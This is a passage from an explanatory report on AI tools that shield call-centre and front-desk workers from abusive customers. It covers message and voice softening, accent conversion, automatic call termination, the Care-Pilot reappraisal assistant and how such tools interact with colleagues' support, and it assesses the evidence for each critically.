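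Software can check for some of these errors. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that tells one model to preserve every fact, name and number, then uses a second model to test whether the rewrite contradicts the original. This would catch a rewrite that moved the passenger's flight to Friday. It would probably miss the deleted threat, because an omission doesn't contradict the original. A developer could also check whether everything in the original still follows from the rewrite.

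### Making an angry caller sound calmer

Telephone calls leave much less time for rewriting. *Generative AI-based Emotional Protection System for Call Center Agents* (Ryu and Seol, 2025) describes a system that transcribes the caller's speech, rewrites it politely and reads the result to the worker in a synthetic voice. The delay averaged 3.61 seconds for a ten-syllable sentence and 4.27 seconds for a twenty-syllable one. Ryu and Seol consider this acceptable by the standards of AI interpreting between languages, but an angry caller may take four seconds of silence as another insult. Their evaluation centred on the delay rather than workers' stress.

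SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms company, avoids this problem by changing the caller's tone but not the words. SoftBank (2024) called its system "Emotion Canceling" during development. The commercial version, SoftVoice, analyses features of the caller's voice such as pitch and intensity, and makes the aggressive ones calmer before the worker hears them. The AI learned from 60,000 hours of recordings, including shouting, according to Asia News Network's *Japan's SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026). In an earlier description, Government Technology's *How might an 'emotion-canceling' AI help call center workers?*, the worker switches it on with one click.

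SoftBank (2026) reports that the system lowered an index of perceived anger by more than 30% in development tests, with no measurable harm to call quality or handling times. Asia News Network describes the result as a fall of over 30% in employees' "mental burdens", which is a much stronger claim. SoftBank's index measures how angry the voice sounds, and a caller can sound less angry while still insulting the worker. The company only infers from the index that stress may fall.

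SoftVoice has been on sale since 2 February 2026, but neither SoftBank's announcement nor Asia News Network's report names a call centre that uses it or gives results for workers' exhaustion or resignations.

A smaller Japanese company, Knowledge Flow, replaces the customer's voice with a live transcript. Workers using its TextPhone system answer aloud as usual and don't hear the shouting, but they still read the insults. Selected firms began piloting the system in June 2026, according to PR Times' *A New Approach to Customer Harassment Prevention* (2026).

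*Supporting Interpersonal Emotion Regulation of Call Center Workers via Customer Voice Modulation* (Lee, Nam and Lee, 2024) reports the most informative experiment on softened voices. An actor played a customer demanding a service the company couldn't provide, in both a neutral and an aggressive tone. The researchers then lowered the pitch by 50 hertz, flattened it into a monotone, or did both. Thirteen people rated the original and altered clips.

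Making the aggressive voice monotone reduced listeners' stress, both on its own and combined with a lower pitch. Lowering the pitch alone made no clear difference. The monotone alone seemed the best compromise, because listeners felt less agitated but still recognised the customer's anger. The combination changed their reading of the customer's emotions the most. Listeners said they could still follow the content, but with a sample of 13, a moderate loss of understanding could easily go unnoticed.

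The test conditions were very different from a call-centre shift. Eleven of the 13 listeners were students, none had done call-centre work, and they heard short recordings without having to answer. Lee and colleagues also suggest that the monotone may reduce stress by making the caller seem less human. If so, the filter could lower exhaustion while encouraging depersonalisation.

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 call-centre workers, most of whom welcomed automatic volume control. One said high-pitched voices hurt her ears. Another associated very low male voices with a traumatic experience and felt stressed from the start of such calls, so lowering the pitch might make her more stressed. This is a good reason to let each worker choose the settings.

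### Changing the worker's accent

Other software alters the worker's voice instead of the caller's. Sanas, an American company, sells a tool that makes workers in countries such as India and the Philippines sound more like Americans. The company argues that this prevents abuse, because some callers turn hostile when they hear a foreign accent.

*12 of the Top 20 Customer Service BPOs* (Mitchell, 2024), an article about outsourcing firms, reports a Sanas co-founder's claims that workers were "dealing with a lot less abuse" and that firms using the company's tool had cut turnover by as much as 50%. Both claims come from the seller, and 50% is the best case, not the average. Praise from firms that use the tool isn't always independent either. Teleperformance, a large outsourcing firm that uses it, has invested $13 million in Sanas, according to IBTimes UK's *Teleperformance uses AI to 'Neutralise'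 Indian Accents to Help Reduce Miscommunication*.

The claim is still plausible, since a caller can't mock an accent he doesn't hear, but the software doesn't change his prejudice. HR Reporter's *'The goal is not to erase accents'* notes that critics also worry about discrimination, workers' autonomy and deceiving customers. A worker who receives fewer insults may still resent having to sound like somebody else all day, and turnover figures alone wouldn't show that resentment.

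### What the filter might hide

The most serious danger is that the filter hides a threat. If it removes the passenger's last sentence, the clerk may walk to the car park that night without knowing about the threat. A developer could program the filter to leave threats unchanged and send them to a supervisor or security guard. The software would then have to recognise threats, including polite ones, and somebody else would have to read them. That shifts part of the burden to another person, which may be sensible if that person has the training and authority to act.

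A filter may also lead the worker to misjudge how upset the customer is. One of the workers Lee and colleagues interviewed warned that hiding emotion could cause "unnecessary conflicts", and another wanted the system to find some other way to show what was going on. Mitchell (2024) adds in *Contact Centers Are Turning to AI Filters to Protect Staff* that workers might offer too little empathy or miss the urgency of a problem.

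Some designers have tried to soften abuse without hiding the customer's anger. TechSpot reported that SoftBank meant its system to make callers sound less harsh but still upset. For text, *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) describes a method in which a model replaces vulgar expressions but preserves the emotional tone, and people then correct its drafts. A similar filter could remove "stupid" and "lazy" from the passenger's message and keep her fury about the insulin. But human correction would be too slow for live chat, and whoever did it would have to read the abuse.

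Softening abuse can also make it harder to document. ProxyLLM changes only what appears on the screen and keeps the original message, while SoftVoice includes call recording. It is unclear from SoftBank's announcement whether the recording keeps the caller's unaltered voice, which would matter in a dispute over whether she was shouting. Even complete records help only if someone knows to check them. A clerk who sees only the polite version of a message has no reason to report the customer, so reported incidents would fall even if customers were as abusive as before. The software could prevent this by logging abuse automatically, without making the worker read it.

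The customer may also feel unheard. If she is screaming and the clerk answers as though she had made a mild enquiry, she may conclude that he isn't listening and scream louder. In *More and more call centres in Japan using AI* (Uechi and Kise, 2024), Masayuki Kiriu, a Toyo University professor who studies customer harassment, says that companies resolve dissatisfaction by listening carefully and earnestly. He was criticising prescribed AI responses, but his point also applies to filters if they remove the feeling that the worker is supposed to acknowledge. Lee and colleagues tested only the listener's side of the conversation. They recommend asking customers for consent before analysing the emotion in their voices.

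Letting the clerk open the original with one click answers several of these objections. He can check a message that seems oddly calm, copy the exact words into a complaint and decide for himself how much to read. ProxyLLM already offers the original as one of its settings. But a worker who doesn't trust the filter may imagine something worse than what the customer wrote, and may open every original, which means reading the abuse as well as the softened version. A short, accurate label, such as "very angry, insults removed, no threat found", might reduce the temptation to look.

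### Warn the caller, then hang up

Some systems detect abuse and help end the call. In October 2025 the South Korean telecoms company LG Uplus added this feature to a work-phone app with about 30,000 active lines. According to the Asia Business Daily's *If Abusive Language Is Detected During a Call, the Call Is Ended*, the phone vibrates when the software detects abusive language. If the worker then presses a report button, the app ends the call and notifies an administrator. The worker has already heard the insult by then, so the system only limits further exposure.

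LG Uplus says internal tests showed an accuracy of over 95%. Most calls aren't abusive, though, so even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 calls are abusive, and the software judges 95% of both abusive and ordinary calls correctly. It would catch 19 of the abusive calls and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 ordinary ones, so most of its alarms would be false. A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers a vibration, but if it ends the call, it cuts off somebody who needed help. At the Chinese power company, a worker told Qin and colleagues that the assistant judged callers' attitude by volume alone and often flagged normal speech. Most workers there ignored the labels.

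Other Korean systems give the software more control. KT, another telecoms company, has a service for offices that plays a message before each call, saying that the call is being recorded and that abuse may end it. If the caller becomes abusive or stays on the line too long, the service plays a warning and then hangs up, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Hang Up If Abusive" KT Call Manager Strengthens Protection Features for Counselors*. The city of Gwangmyeong piloted a similar system in April 2026 and introduced it fully on 12 May. The Asia Business Daily's *Gwangmyeong Introduces 'Automatic Call Termination System' to Address Verbal Abuse* reports that the city expects less harm to staff and faster service for other residents, but gives no measurements of either.

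The time limit is harder to defend than the rule on abuse, because a long call may come from a bully, a frightened or confused person, or somebody with a complicated problem that the office has failed to solve.

Employers can also protect workers without AI. Seoul's city helpline gives its operators a printed flip-calendar with scripts for five steps: an empathetic alternative, a request for restraint, a formal warning, disconnection and intervention by a supervisor (Jhoo, 2026, *Seoul launches playbook to help call centers deal with hostile callers*). An operator can tell a grieving caller from a bully better than a volume meter can, but she has to listen to the abuse while she decides.

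Hanging up doesn't solve the caller's problem. The passenger still has no insulin, and she may ring back angrier and reach a different clerk, which would shift the abuse to a colleague. Seoul's helpline partly addresses this with a review committee that can restrict persistent offenders' calls and start legal action on the worker's behalf.

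## Can an AI system help a worker stay calm during a hostile conversation?

Some hostility will get past any filter, and the worker then has to manage his own anger while the customer waits for an answer. A colleague might help by quietly pointing out that the passenger is only frightened about her insulin. Researchers have built AI systems that offer similar help on the worker's screen during the conversation.

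### Emoticons for the customer's mood

*Half human, half machine* (Henkel, Bromuri and colleagues, 2020) describes an early experiment, a four-week field study at the call centres of two Dutch pension funds. Software analysed the caller's voice and every three seconds showed the worker one of seven emoticons, for anger, fear, happiness, surprise, disgust, sadness or no clear emotion. Workers decided for themselves how to respond. The software was right about 67% of the time, compared with 56 to 64% for untrained listeners judging isolated clips of speech.

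Twenty workers had the emoticons and twenty did not, and they took 2,459 calls in total. After each call they rated it on seven-point scales. Those with the emoticons tried harder to change the customer's mood (4.87 against 3.19) and felt more successful at it (5.12 against 3.89). They reported that 8.4% of their customers ended the call in a negative mood, compared with 18.1% in the other group, even though more of their calls had started badly. But the workers judged the customers' moods themselves, and someone who has just watched an angry emoticon turn into a smiling one may well report a happier customer, whether or not the software was right.

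The workers gained less than the customers seem to have. Their average stress was slightly higher with the emoticons (1.58 against 1.42), and their well-being during calls was almost identical (5.98 against 6.00). Henkel and colleagues found that workers felt better when they calmed somebody down but worse because of the added stress, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The researchers attribute this stress to the unfamiliar technology. They cite research in which such novelty effects last about two months, so their study may have ended before the workers got used to the software. The extra effort is a less likely cause, because workers did not report more stress on the calls where they tried harder.

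Only 5.7% of the calls began with an angry customer, so the experiment provides little evidence about abuse. It also predates the language models that can now write advice. By January 2026, *Augmenting human service agents with intelligent technologies* (Waelbers, Henkel and Bromuri, 2026) had reviewed 99 studies from the previous decade on technology that assists service workers.

### How Care-Pilot writes a reappraisal

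Das Swain and colleagues designed their assistant, Care-Pilot, to help with the worker's feelings rather than the customer's. A language model produces each supportive message in three steps:

1. It summarises how the customer is behaving.
2. It infers the negative thought that this behaviour is likely to provoke in the worker.
3. It writes a message that offers a reappraisal of that thought.

The sequence resembles the "thought record" of cognitive behavioural therapy, an exercise in which patients write down an upsetting situation, the thought that came with it and a more balanced alternative. Patients do the writing themselves partly for practice, whereas a worker using Care-Pilot only has to read, which is easier during an argument but may teach the worker less.

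Das Swain and colleagues illustrate the method with a complaint about lost baggage. It could also be applied to the passenger without her insulin, who has just asked the clerk whether he is stupid or lazy. The summary might be that she is attacking his competence because she still doesn't have her bag after three messages. The clerk's inferred thought might be "I'm useless at this, and she can tell." The message on his screen could read: "It hurts to have your ability questioned when you are trying to help. Her anger probably comes from fear of running out of medicine and doesn't reflect your skill. You could acknowledge the urgency first, then tell her exactly what you are doing to trace the bag."

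A colleague might write, "Not your fault, she's scared. Find the bag and forget the rest." Both messages reinterpret the passenger's anger as fear. The longer one also names the clerk's feeling and suggests what to say next, but he has to read it while the passenger is typing her fourth complaint.

The second step involves the most guesswork. The clerk's employer requires him to be polite, so his replies give little sign of what he feels, and the model has to infer it largely from the customer's behaviour. If he was thinking about the last bus home, a message reassuring him about his competence could make him start worrying about it.

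### Are the AI's messages any better than a colleague's?

Das Swain and colleagues asked 116 front-office workers to write supportive messages for incidents of customer incivility. Another 143 workers rated messages by people and by the AI system, Care-Pilot, without knowing which was which. The raters found the AI's messages more empathetic overall, with an effect size of about 0.35.

This effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores:

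d = (average for AI − average for people) / standard deviation

If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.35 means that a randomly chosen AI message would score higher than a randomly chosen human one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The AI's largest advantage, 0.48, was on whether the message was actionable, meaning that it gave the worker something to do. On that measure, the AI message would score higher about 63% of the time. The AI's lead was therefore real but modest, and many of the workers' messages were better than many of Care-Pilot's.

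Care-Pilot's messages were also 68% longer than the workers' messages, and a reader would need about 16 years of schooling to follow them easily (a university degree in the United States), compared with 12 (a high-school diploma). Because the language is harder, the extra reading time would probably be more than 68%. The raters could take their time, but a clerk in a live chat has a customer waiting, and the experiments on verbal aggression suggest that his working memory is already impaired. A developer could fix much of this by instructing the model to write two plain sentences, although shorter messages might lose some of the detail that raters liked.

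Longer messages may also look more caring simply because they are long. In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) adjusted for length in a study of replies to people who had suffered verbal harassment, and the AI replies still looked more caring.

One study collected 3,652 replies to six insulting social media comments, ranging from "You're an idiot" to "You deserve to die." The replies came from 604 members of the public, 216 mental health professionals and four language models. GPT-4o then scored each reply from 1 to 7 for taking the person's perspective, validating their emotions and suggesting action. The AI replies averaged 5.86 on perspective-taking, while the professionals' replies averaged 2.64.

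That gap of more than three points comes from GPT-4o's scoring of replies that it had partly written. In the second part, 431 people read a selection of the replies, and their scores for perspective-taking were much closer, at 4.95 for GPT-4o's replies and 4.23 for the professionals'. Language models seem to give generous scores to the kind of empathy they produce.

The 431 readers still preferred the AI's replies on every measure. They felt more heard (5.43 on a seven-point scale, against 4.15 for the professionals and 4.39 for the public) and more able to cope (5.45 against 3.83 and 3.96). When they chose between the replies directly, 68% picked the AI's, and 81% did so when the insult was severe.

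These readers came from an online research panel and were not service workers facing a real customer. Bergner and colleagues asked them to imagine that a stranger had insulted them on social media. Only 239 of them said they had experienced harassment online, though the results in that group were much the same. The measure of coping also favoured replies with a lot of advice. One of its statements was "This response helps me to make a plan of action and follow it", and the AI replies contained 5.6 coping strategies on average, compared with 1.3 in the human replies. The professionals had to answer an isolated comment in a text box, whereas they would normally start by asking the patient questions.

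The kind of advice differed too. About 75% of the strategies from members of the public were forms of avoidance, such as ignoring or blocking the harasser, while 65% of the AI's dealt with the problem more directly, for example by reporting the person, setting boundaries, keeping evidence or seeking support. Avoidance is little use to a clerk who has to keep talking to a passenger while he looks for their suitcase. The AI's advice suits him better, provided his employer lets him set boundaries, but confronting the passenger, which also counts as a direct strategy, could get him fired.

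In both studies, readers liked AI-written support, and Das Swain and colleagues rightly chose front-office workers as raters. But a message can read well to someone who is calm and still do nothing for a worker who is upset during a hostile conversation.

### Twenty workers and a simulated bad day

Das Swain and colleagues came closer to real conditions by having 20 workers deal with simulated hostile customers, with and without Care-Pilot. During the exercise, the workers completed surveys about the demands of the task, the resources they felt they had and their mood. The researchers then interviewed them.

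The workers reported lower cognitive demands with Care-Pilot, with a p-value of 0.09. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance in about 9% of such studies, and researchers usually require less than 5%. None of the other measures changed significantly either. Testing several measures also makes it more likely that one will look promising by chance. With five unrelated measures, for example, a tool that had no effect would still produce at least one p-value of 0.09 or lower about 38% of the time (1 − 0.91⁵).

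Care-Pilot may have a benefit that the study was too small to detect clearly. When 20 people do a task both with and without help, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if it is at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Few workplace interventions have a benefit that large, and a smaller one could still be useful to someone who deals with five hostile customers a day.

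The order of the conversations is a more serious problem, as Das Swain and colleagues acknowledge. Workers always had Care-Pilot's help with the last hostile customer. By then they had practised and knew roughly what to expect, which could make the task feel less demanding even without AI. They might also have been more tired, which would hide some of the benefit. Giving half of the workers Care-Pilot with an earlier hostile customer would have largely separated its effect from those of practice and fatigue.

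Simulated customers also can't complain to a manager, leave a bad rating or confront the worker after a shift. The surveys did not include a burnout scale, and such a short exercise could hardly have affected burnout anyway. The study therefore can't show whether Care-Pilot reduces exhaustion or depersonalisation, or makes workers less likely to quit.

The interviews are more informative about how such a tool might work. Workers said that Care-Pilot helped them avoid retaliating, return their attention to the task and see the customer as a human being. This last effect matters because it counters depersonalisation. A reminder that the passenger is frightened would calm workers by making her seem more human, whereas a monotone voice filter may calm them by making the caller seem less human. However, the workers were talking to the people who had built the tool, so they may have described it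 too favourably.

They also thought Care-Pilot could stand in for colleagues when none were there to help, which seems plausible for someone working from home or alone on a night desk. Even in a full office, a colleague may be dealing with a hostile customer of her own, and comforting the clerk takes time and energy. If a message from the AI comforts the clerk instead, it reduces the colleague's burden as well as the clerk's.

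However, the workers insisted that the AI could not replace shared experience. A colleague who has dealt with the same passenger can truthfully say "she did that to me last week". The colleague can also take over the conversation, back the clerk up when he reports the incident, or laugh about it with him afterwards. A language model can sound just as sympathetic, but it has no experience of serving passengers.

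Some workers expected Care-Pilot to become less useful with time. This could happen because they had learned to reappraise for themselves and no longer needed reminding, or because they had stopped reading messages that all sounded alike. A single session can't show which, but employers could get some evidence by switching the tool off after a few months, much as outages at the software company showed that workers had learned from suggested replies. If workers stayed calmer than they were before they had Care-Pilot, they would probably have picked up a skill.

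Another reason for caution is that reappraisal does not always help, and it works less well when stress is intense. Ford and Troy's (2019) review of its costs reports that in some laboratory studies, between a third and a half of participants felt worse after trying to reappraise than when they responded naturally. In a diary study, nearly half of those who tried it during their most stressful event of the day rated their success below the middle of the scale.

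Care-Pilot might help with one cause of these failures by suggesting reappraisals to people who are bad at thinking of their own. But it can't do much when there is little to reinterpret. "She is frightened about her insulin" plausibly explains a passenger's rudeness, but there is no similar explanation for a man who describes what he would like to do to the receptionist after her shift. Care-Pilot is therefore more likely to help with customer incivility than with customer abuse, although a distressed worker would want more help with abuse.

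### Does reappraisal teach workers to tolerate abuse?

Even if Care-Pilot worked perfectly and the clerk finished every hostile chat calm and sympathetic, critics could object that the customer behaved just as badly as before, the airline changed nothing, and the clerk only became better at putting up with abuse. He may also stop reporting it because it no longer upsets him.

Anger is unpleasant, but it also prompts people to refuse bad treatment, so workers who are helped to stay calm may tolerate more abuse. None of the front-office studies above tests this directly, but evidence from other settings makes it plausible. Ford and Troy describe experiments in which people played an economic game and accepted or rejected other players' offers. Those who used reappraisal to reduce negative emotions such as outrage accepted more unfair offers, which Ford and Troy think makes people easier to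 exploit. They also cite research suggesting that people who play down a romantic partner's aggression may be more likely to stay in an abusive relationship.

A clerk's job differs from both cases in how much he can do about the situation, and this affects how convincing the objection is. According to Ford and Troy, reappraisal is associated with better psychological health when people face stress they can't control, and with worse health when they could have done something about it. If the airline forbids its staff to end a chat and ignores their reports, reappraisal may be the clerk's best option. If he can warn the passenger, disconnect and have her banned, calming messages might make him less likely to do so. An employer should therefore not take the success of a tool like Care-Pilot as evidence that its workers are well protected, since the tool may work best where they have no other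 protection.

Philosophers have raised a deeper worry, which applies even if reappraisal doesn't lead to worse treatment later. In *Anger, Affective Injustice and Emotion Regulation*, Archer and Mills discuss people who are pressured to let go of their anger about oppression. They build on Amia Srinivasan's idea of "affective injustice", an injustice that people suffer as beings with emotions. When somebody has good reason to be angry, asking her to stop wrongs her a second time, because she has to set aside a correct judgement about what happened to her.

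On this view, reappraisal is most objectionable when it changes that judgement. Archer and Mills give the example of a woman who feels less angry about sexual harassment because she persuades herself that it wasn't harassment, and so loses her reason to challenge it. She could take a broader view of life without making this mistake, though that can come close to ignoring the problem. It can also backfire, because she may see the incident as one of many and become angrier. Workers who rely on surface acting hide their anger instead, but Archer and Mills don't recommend this either, because research links suppression to poorer well-being and heart disease.

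Most rude customers are not oppressors, and Archer and Mills were not writing about customer service. Their argument applies most clearly to customers' racist or sexual abuse of workers, and less clearly to a passenger who snaps at a clerk because her medicine is missing. But their distinction helps in judging what an AI system should write. A message could include both "She is afraid of running out of insulin," which may well be true, and "She had no right to call you stupid." But if she had mocked the clerk's accent, "She didn't mean it personally" would be false, and a tool that wrote it would mislead him for the sake of the airline's service standards.

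Archer and Mills also accept that people may control how they react to anger without getting rid of it, for example by counting to ten before answering. Some of what workers valued in Care-Pilot is similar. A message that stops the clerk from typing "look for it yourself" protects his job, and he can still be furious and file a report after the chat.

Management researchers have been more favourable to reappraisal at work. *Justice perceptions and reappraisal* (2023) proposes that it can keep employees resilient when they are treated less fairly than their peers. This benefits the employee, but critics would reply that managers have less reason to end unfair treatment when their staff cope well with it.

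Das Swain and colleagues accept part of the objection. They agree that workers should not have to tolerate some kinds of incivility, and that helping workers regulate their emotions is not the right answer to every customer. This is a sensible limit, but somebody has to decide where it lies. A language model will miss some abuse and flag some acceptable behaviour, as the software that detects abusive calls does, and an employer may be slow to give up a paying customer.

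A developer could add such a limit fairly easily, because Care-Pilot already summarises the customer's behaviour before it writes to the worker. The system could check that summary for threats, sexual harassment and slurs. If it found any, it could skip the reappraisal and show the worker how to end the conversation and report the customer. For lesser rudeness, it could offer the calming message and save the customer's exact words in case the worker wanted to complain later. Workers would need some control over that record, since an employer could also use it to assess how they cope.

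Researchers could also measure whether calming messages make workers more tolerant of abuse. They could give the tool to a random half of a call centre's workers and compare how often each group reports customers, using the chat logs to check how much abuse each group received. If workers with the tool reported fewer customers for the same amount of abuse, the critics would have a strong case, even if those workers felt better at the end of their shifts.

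## Does AI support replace the support of colleagues or add to it?

Workers calmed one another down long before Care-Pilot existed. When the passenger without her insulin leaves the chat, the clerk turns to the woman at the next desk and reads out the worst of it. She says nobody should have to put up with that. She also tells him the night supervisor can pay for a courier when a bag contains medicine, which he didn't know. Another colleague says he has had four similar chats this week, all since the airline cut its baggage-tracing team.

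In two minutes the clerk has received sympathy, a useful tip and confirmation that the customer was wrong. He has also learned that his bad evening is part of a pattern, which the three of them can raise with their manager.

*Communities of Coping* (Korczynski, 2003) draws on research in four call centres in Australia and the United States. Irate and abusive customers cause workers pain, and because abuse is a regular part of the job, workers tend to turn to each other to cope. Korczynski named the groups they form "communities of coping" and treats this mutual support as part of what Hochschild called collective emotional labour, in which workers manage their feelings together. The groups were informal but close-knit, and they affected how far managers could control social relations at work. Workers who discuss their experiences with each other can decide together that some behaviour is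 unacceptable and demand, for example, the right to hang up, which a union can then bargain over.

An AI tool could add to this support or displace it. How much that matters depends on how much good colleagues do.

### Does talking to colleagues protect workers?

Talking about difficult calls seems to help straight away. In *Alleviating the Burden of Emotional Labor* (McCance, Nye and colleagues, 2013), participants played workers on a fictitious technical-support hotline and took either three easy calls or three difficult ones. Afterwards, some talked about the facts of the calls, some about their feelings and some about the positive side of the experience, while the rest did an unrelated task. The difficult calls made people angrier, and all three kinds of talk reduced their anger.

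In Social Science Space's *Is Social Sharing Beneficial For Employees When Dealing With Difficult Situations*, the researchers say they had expected positive talk to work best and wish they had included a group who talked without getting any response. Such a group would help in judging AI because it would show how much of the benefit comes from putting the experience into words, which a worker can also do with a machine, and how much comes from another person's reaction.

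Over a longer period, employees who talked more about mistreatment reported both higher well-being and more emotional exhaustion, according to *Customer Mistreatment, Employee Health, and Job Performance*, the study of 737 Chinese call-centre employees behind HKUST's advice on brooding. The researchers suggest that talking brings people closer and helps them make sense of what happened, but also brings back the bad feelings each time. The employees talked to partners, family and friends as well as colleagues. Exhaustion could also be the cause, since exhausted workers may have more to talk about.

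Other studies ask whether support acts as a buffer, meaning that the same mistreatment does less harm to workers whose colleagues support them. The usual model is:

exhaustion = b₀ + b₁M + b₂S + b₃(M × S)

M is mistreatment and S is support. If b₂ is negative, workers with more support are less exhausted in general. If b₃ is negative, support also weakens the link between mistreatment and exhaustion, which researchers call buffering.

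The clearest evidence that support from colleagues softens the effect of abuse comes from nurse's aides, who face aggression from patients rather than customers. In *Verbal Aggression from Care Recipients as a Risk Factor among Nursing Staff*, the link between verbal aggression and emotional exhaustion was 0.66 on a standardised scale among aides with little support from colleagues. Among those with a lot of support, it was 0.21, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

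Results from customer service are much less encouraging. For *Service Under Strain*, Arslan, Kendir and Özçelik Bozkurt (2025) surveyed 397 restaurant and front-desk staff in 22 five-star hotels in Antalya, Turkey. Colleagues' support did not significantly change the link between customer incivility and either job stress (b₃ = 0.06) or the intention to quit (−0.05). Arslan et al. think staff turnover at resorts may be too high for colleagues' support to matter much. They report that supervisors' support weakened the link between incivility and the intention to quit, but the effect was small (−0.09) and its 95% confidence interval (−0.188 to 0.010) includes zero.

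Support may also be less effective for the workers who need it most. Klingbyle and Chung-Yan (2022), in *Conflict with customers*, surveyed 191 young customer service workers and found that support from colleagues, support from outside work and freedom to decide how to do the job all helped to prevent burnout from general work stress, but helped less as conflict with customers intensified.

In one study, support from colleagues unexpectedly magnified the harm from customer misbehaviour. *The impact of customer misbehavior on frontline employees' work–family conflict* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combined an experiment using written scenarios with 215 hospitality employees and a two-wave survey of 305 people. Misbehaviour led workers to brood, which in turn affected their family life and made them withdraw from work. Perhaps supportive colleagues kept workers talking about the incident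 when they would have done better to drop it.

The effect of support on depersonalisation seems to depend on how often customers are uncivil and how committed workers are to the rules of good service, according to the second study in *Becoming cynical and depersonalized*.

Colleagues' support therefore doesn't reliably buffer staff against rude customers, but losing it could still do harm. In the Antalya hotels, staff with more support from colleagues reported less stress (b₂ = −0.24) and less intention to quit (−0.16), however rude their customers were. These are survey correlations, and may instead reflect that relaxed people get on better with their colleagues.

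### When nobody is there to help

Das Swain and colleagues cite research showing that front-office workers receive little emotional support to begin with, partly because their colleagues may take the customer's side. Some of the workers they interviewed didn't feel close enough to their colleagues to confide in them. One said colleagues had put them down in front of customers, and another said colleagues saw abuse as just part of the job.

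Mistreatment itself may make workers feel less supported, perhaps because they wonder why nobody stepped in. Arvan and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that mistreatment was related to how much support workers thought they received from supervisors and the organisation.

Workload further reduces colleagues' support. When one worker fails to calm a customer, a colleague often has to take over, and interviewees in Das Swain et al. said this extra work made colleagues less willing to teach a better approach. The workers who most need help may therefore exhaust the colleagues who could give it.

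An AI tool can't replace much support from colleagues if a worker has nobody to talk to. The risk is greatest in teams whose members already support one another, and an employer who judges the tool by its results on a night shift where people work alone could easily overlook that risk.

### How AI could add to colleagues' support

A clerk can turn to an AI tool when colleagues are busy, without having to explain the background. If the tool takes care of the small upsets, colleagues may have more patience for the serious ones.

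AI support could also make it easier for workers to talk to other people afterwards. One worker told Das Swain and colleagues that she avoided spending time with her brother after bad shifts because she lacked the energy to explain what had happened. With Care-Pilot doing some of that work, she could imagine talking to him more. This is only a prediction after one session, but it suggests that AI support doesn't have to reduce the support workers get from people.

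A developer could design the tool to encourage workers to talk to colleagues. After a hostile chat, it might write: "Sam dealt with the same passenger on Tuesday and is on a break at nine. Would you like to message him?" The clerk would get sympathy from somebody who knows the passenger, and both would find out that they weren't alone. But Sam would have to agree to this. If the tool sends every upset worker to the kindest person in the office, it shifts the emotional labour to that person.

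AI could also teach colleagues to support each other better. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 people practised comforting a language model that played somebody with a problem at work or at home. Many felt empathy but failed to express it. An AI coach gave some participants personal feedback between conversations, and 21.6% of them improved by more than measurement error could explain, compared with 2.9% of those who got no feedback.

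The coached participants asked more questions, acknowledged feelings more often and gave less unsolicited advice. A language model scored most of this, which calls for caution, although human raters also judged the higher-scoring conversations more empathic. The participants were members of the American public who practised on an AI partner in a single experiment, so the study can't show whether a tired clerk would be kinder to a colleague a month later.

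### People choose human empathy but rate AI's higher

Workers might prefer a colleague's support even when the AI tool writes better replies. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies of this kind of preference, with almost 700 people from the general public and a university. Participants read about or described an emotional situation, chose to receive a reply from either a person or AI, and then rated the reply. They always knew which they were getting.

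On average, participants chose a person 57% to 62% of the time, but they rated the AI replies as more empathetic and said those replies made them feel more heard. Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox".

The last study is the closest to real life because its 148 participants each described six situations of their own, including some from work or study. They chose a person 58% of the time, but about a quarter of them chose AI for most of their situations.

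The size of AI's lead depended on who wrote the human replies. When undergraduate research assistants wrote them, AI scored more than 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale. The gap fell to about 0.2 when the researchers used human replies selected for quality, some of them written by trained crisis responders. Participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen, and some may have chosen AI for situations where they expected it to do well.

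Wenger and colleagues point out that the people writing the replies were strangers. These strangers lacked the shared experience that Care-Pilot's users valued in colleagues, so the studies may underestimate the appeal of a good colleague. They may also overestimate the appeal of a bad one, since no participant had to worry that the stranger would repeat the story to a manager.

People value a message partly because of who they think wrote it. *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* reports nine studies with 6,282 people in which AI wrote every reply, but the researchers labelled some as human-written. Participants found those replies more empathic and supportive, but valued them less if they suspected the human had used AI. If workers start using AI to write kind messages to each other, even a message a colleague typed herself may lose some of its value.

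Workers may not turn to colleagues for support even if they prefer it to support from AI. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* notes that people prefer human empathy even if they sometimes have to wait for it. But a clerk in the middle of a hostile chat can't wait, and by the time a colleague is free, the clerk may no longer feel like talking.

### How AI could push colleagues apart

AI could replace colleagues' support most simply by giving workers fewer reasons to ask each other questions. If a clerk learns from an answer-suggestion tool that he can use a courier for medicine, he has no reason to ask the woman at the next desk. This saves her an interruption, but workers often get talking about other things after a question about procedure. A new recruit may find it much easier to ask "can we send a courier?" than to say "that chat upset me."

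Calming messages could have a similar effect if they work well. In the study of 737 call-centre employees, mistreatment led to less brooding and less talking when employees used deep acting. A tool that helps workers reappraise the situation might therefore reduce both. Less brooding is a clear benefit, and because talking had a mixed effect, slightly less of it may not harm the individual worker.

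The loss to the group could be larger. If AI comforts three clerks separately, none of them learns that the other two had the same kind of evening, and nobody connects the abuse with the cuts to the tracing team. Each clerk may feel better, but the manager doesn't hear about the abuse. The software could help by showing the whole team how many hostile chats they had that week and what triggered them, if the employer were willing to share that information.

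Colleagues would also get less practice in helping each other. The coaching experiment suggests that comforting somebody is a skill, and experienced workers pass on much of what they know while comforting others. If the tool handles ordinary rudeness, the next person who needs a colleague's help may have just received a threat, and the colleague may have little idea what to say.

Employers' response to the tool could do more damage than the tool. A manager who believes that software meets workers' emotional needs may cut the break after a difficult call, or give each team leader twice as many workers. One supervisor told Das Swain and colleagues that Care-Pilot could save her from constantly watching how her staff treated customers. That would be a relief for her, but an employer could also use it to justify hiring fewer supervisors.

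### What happens when people work alone

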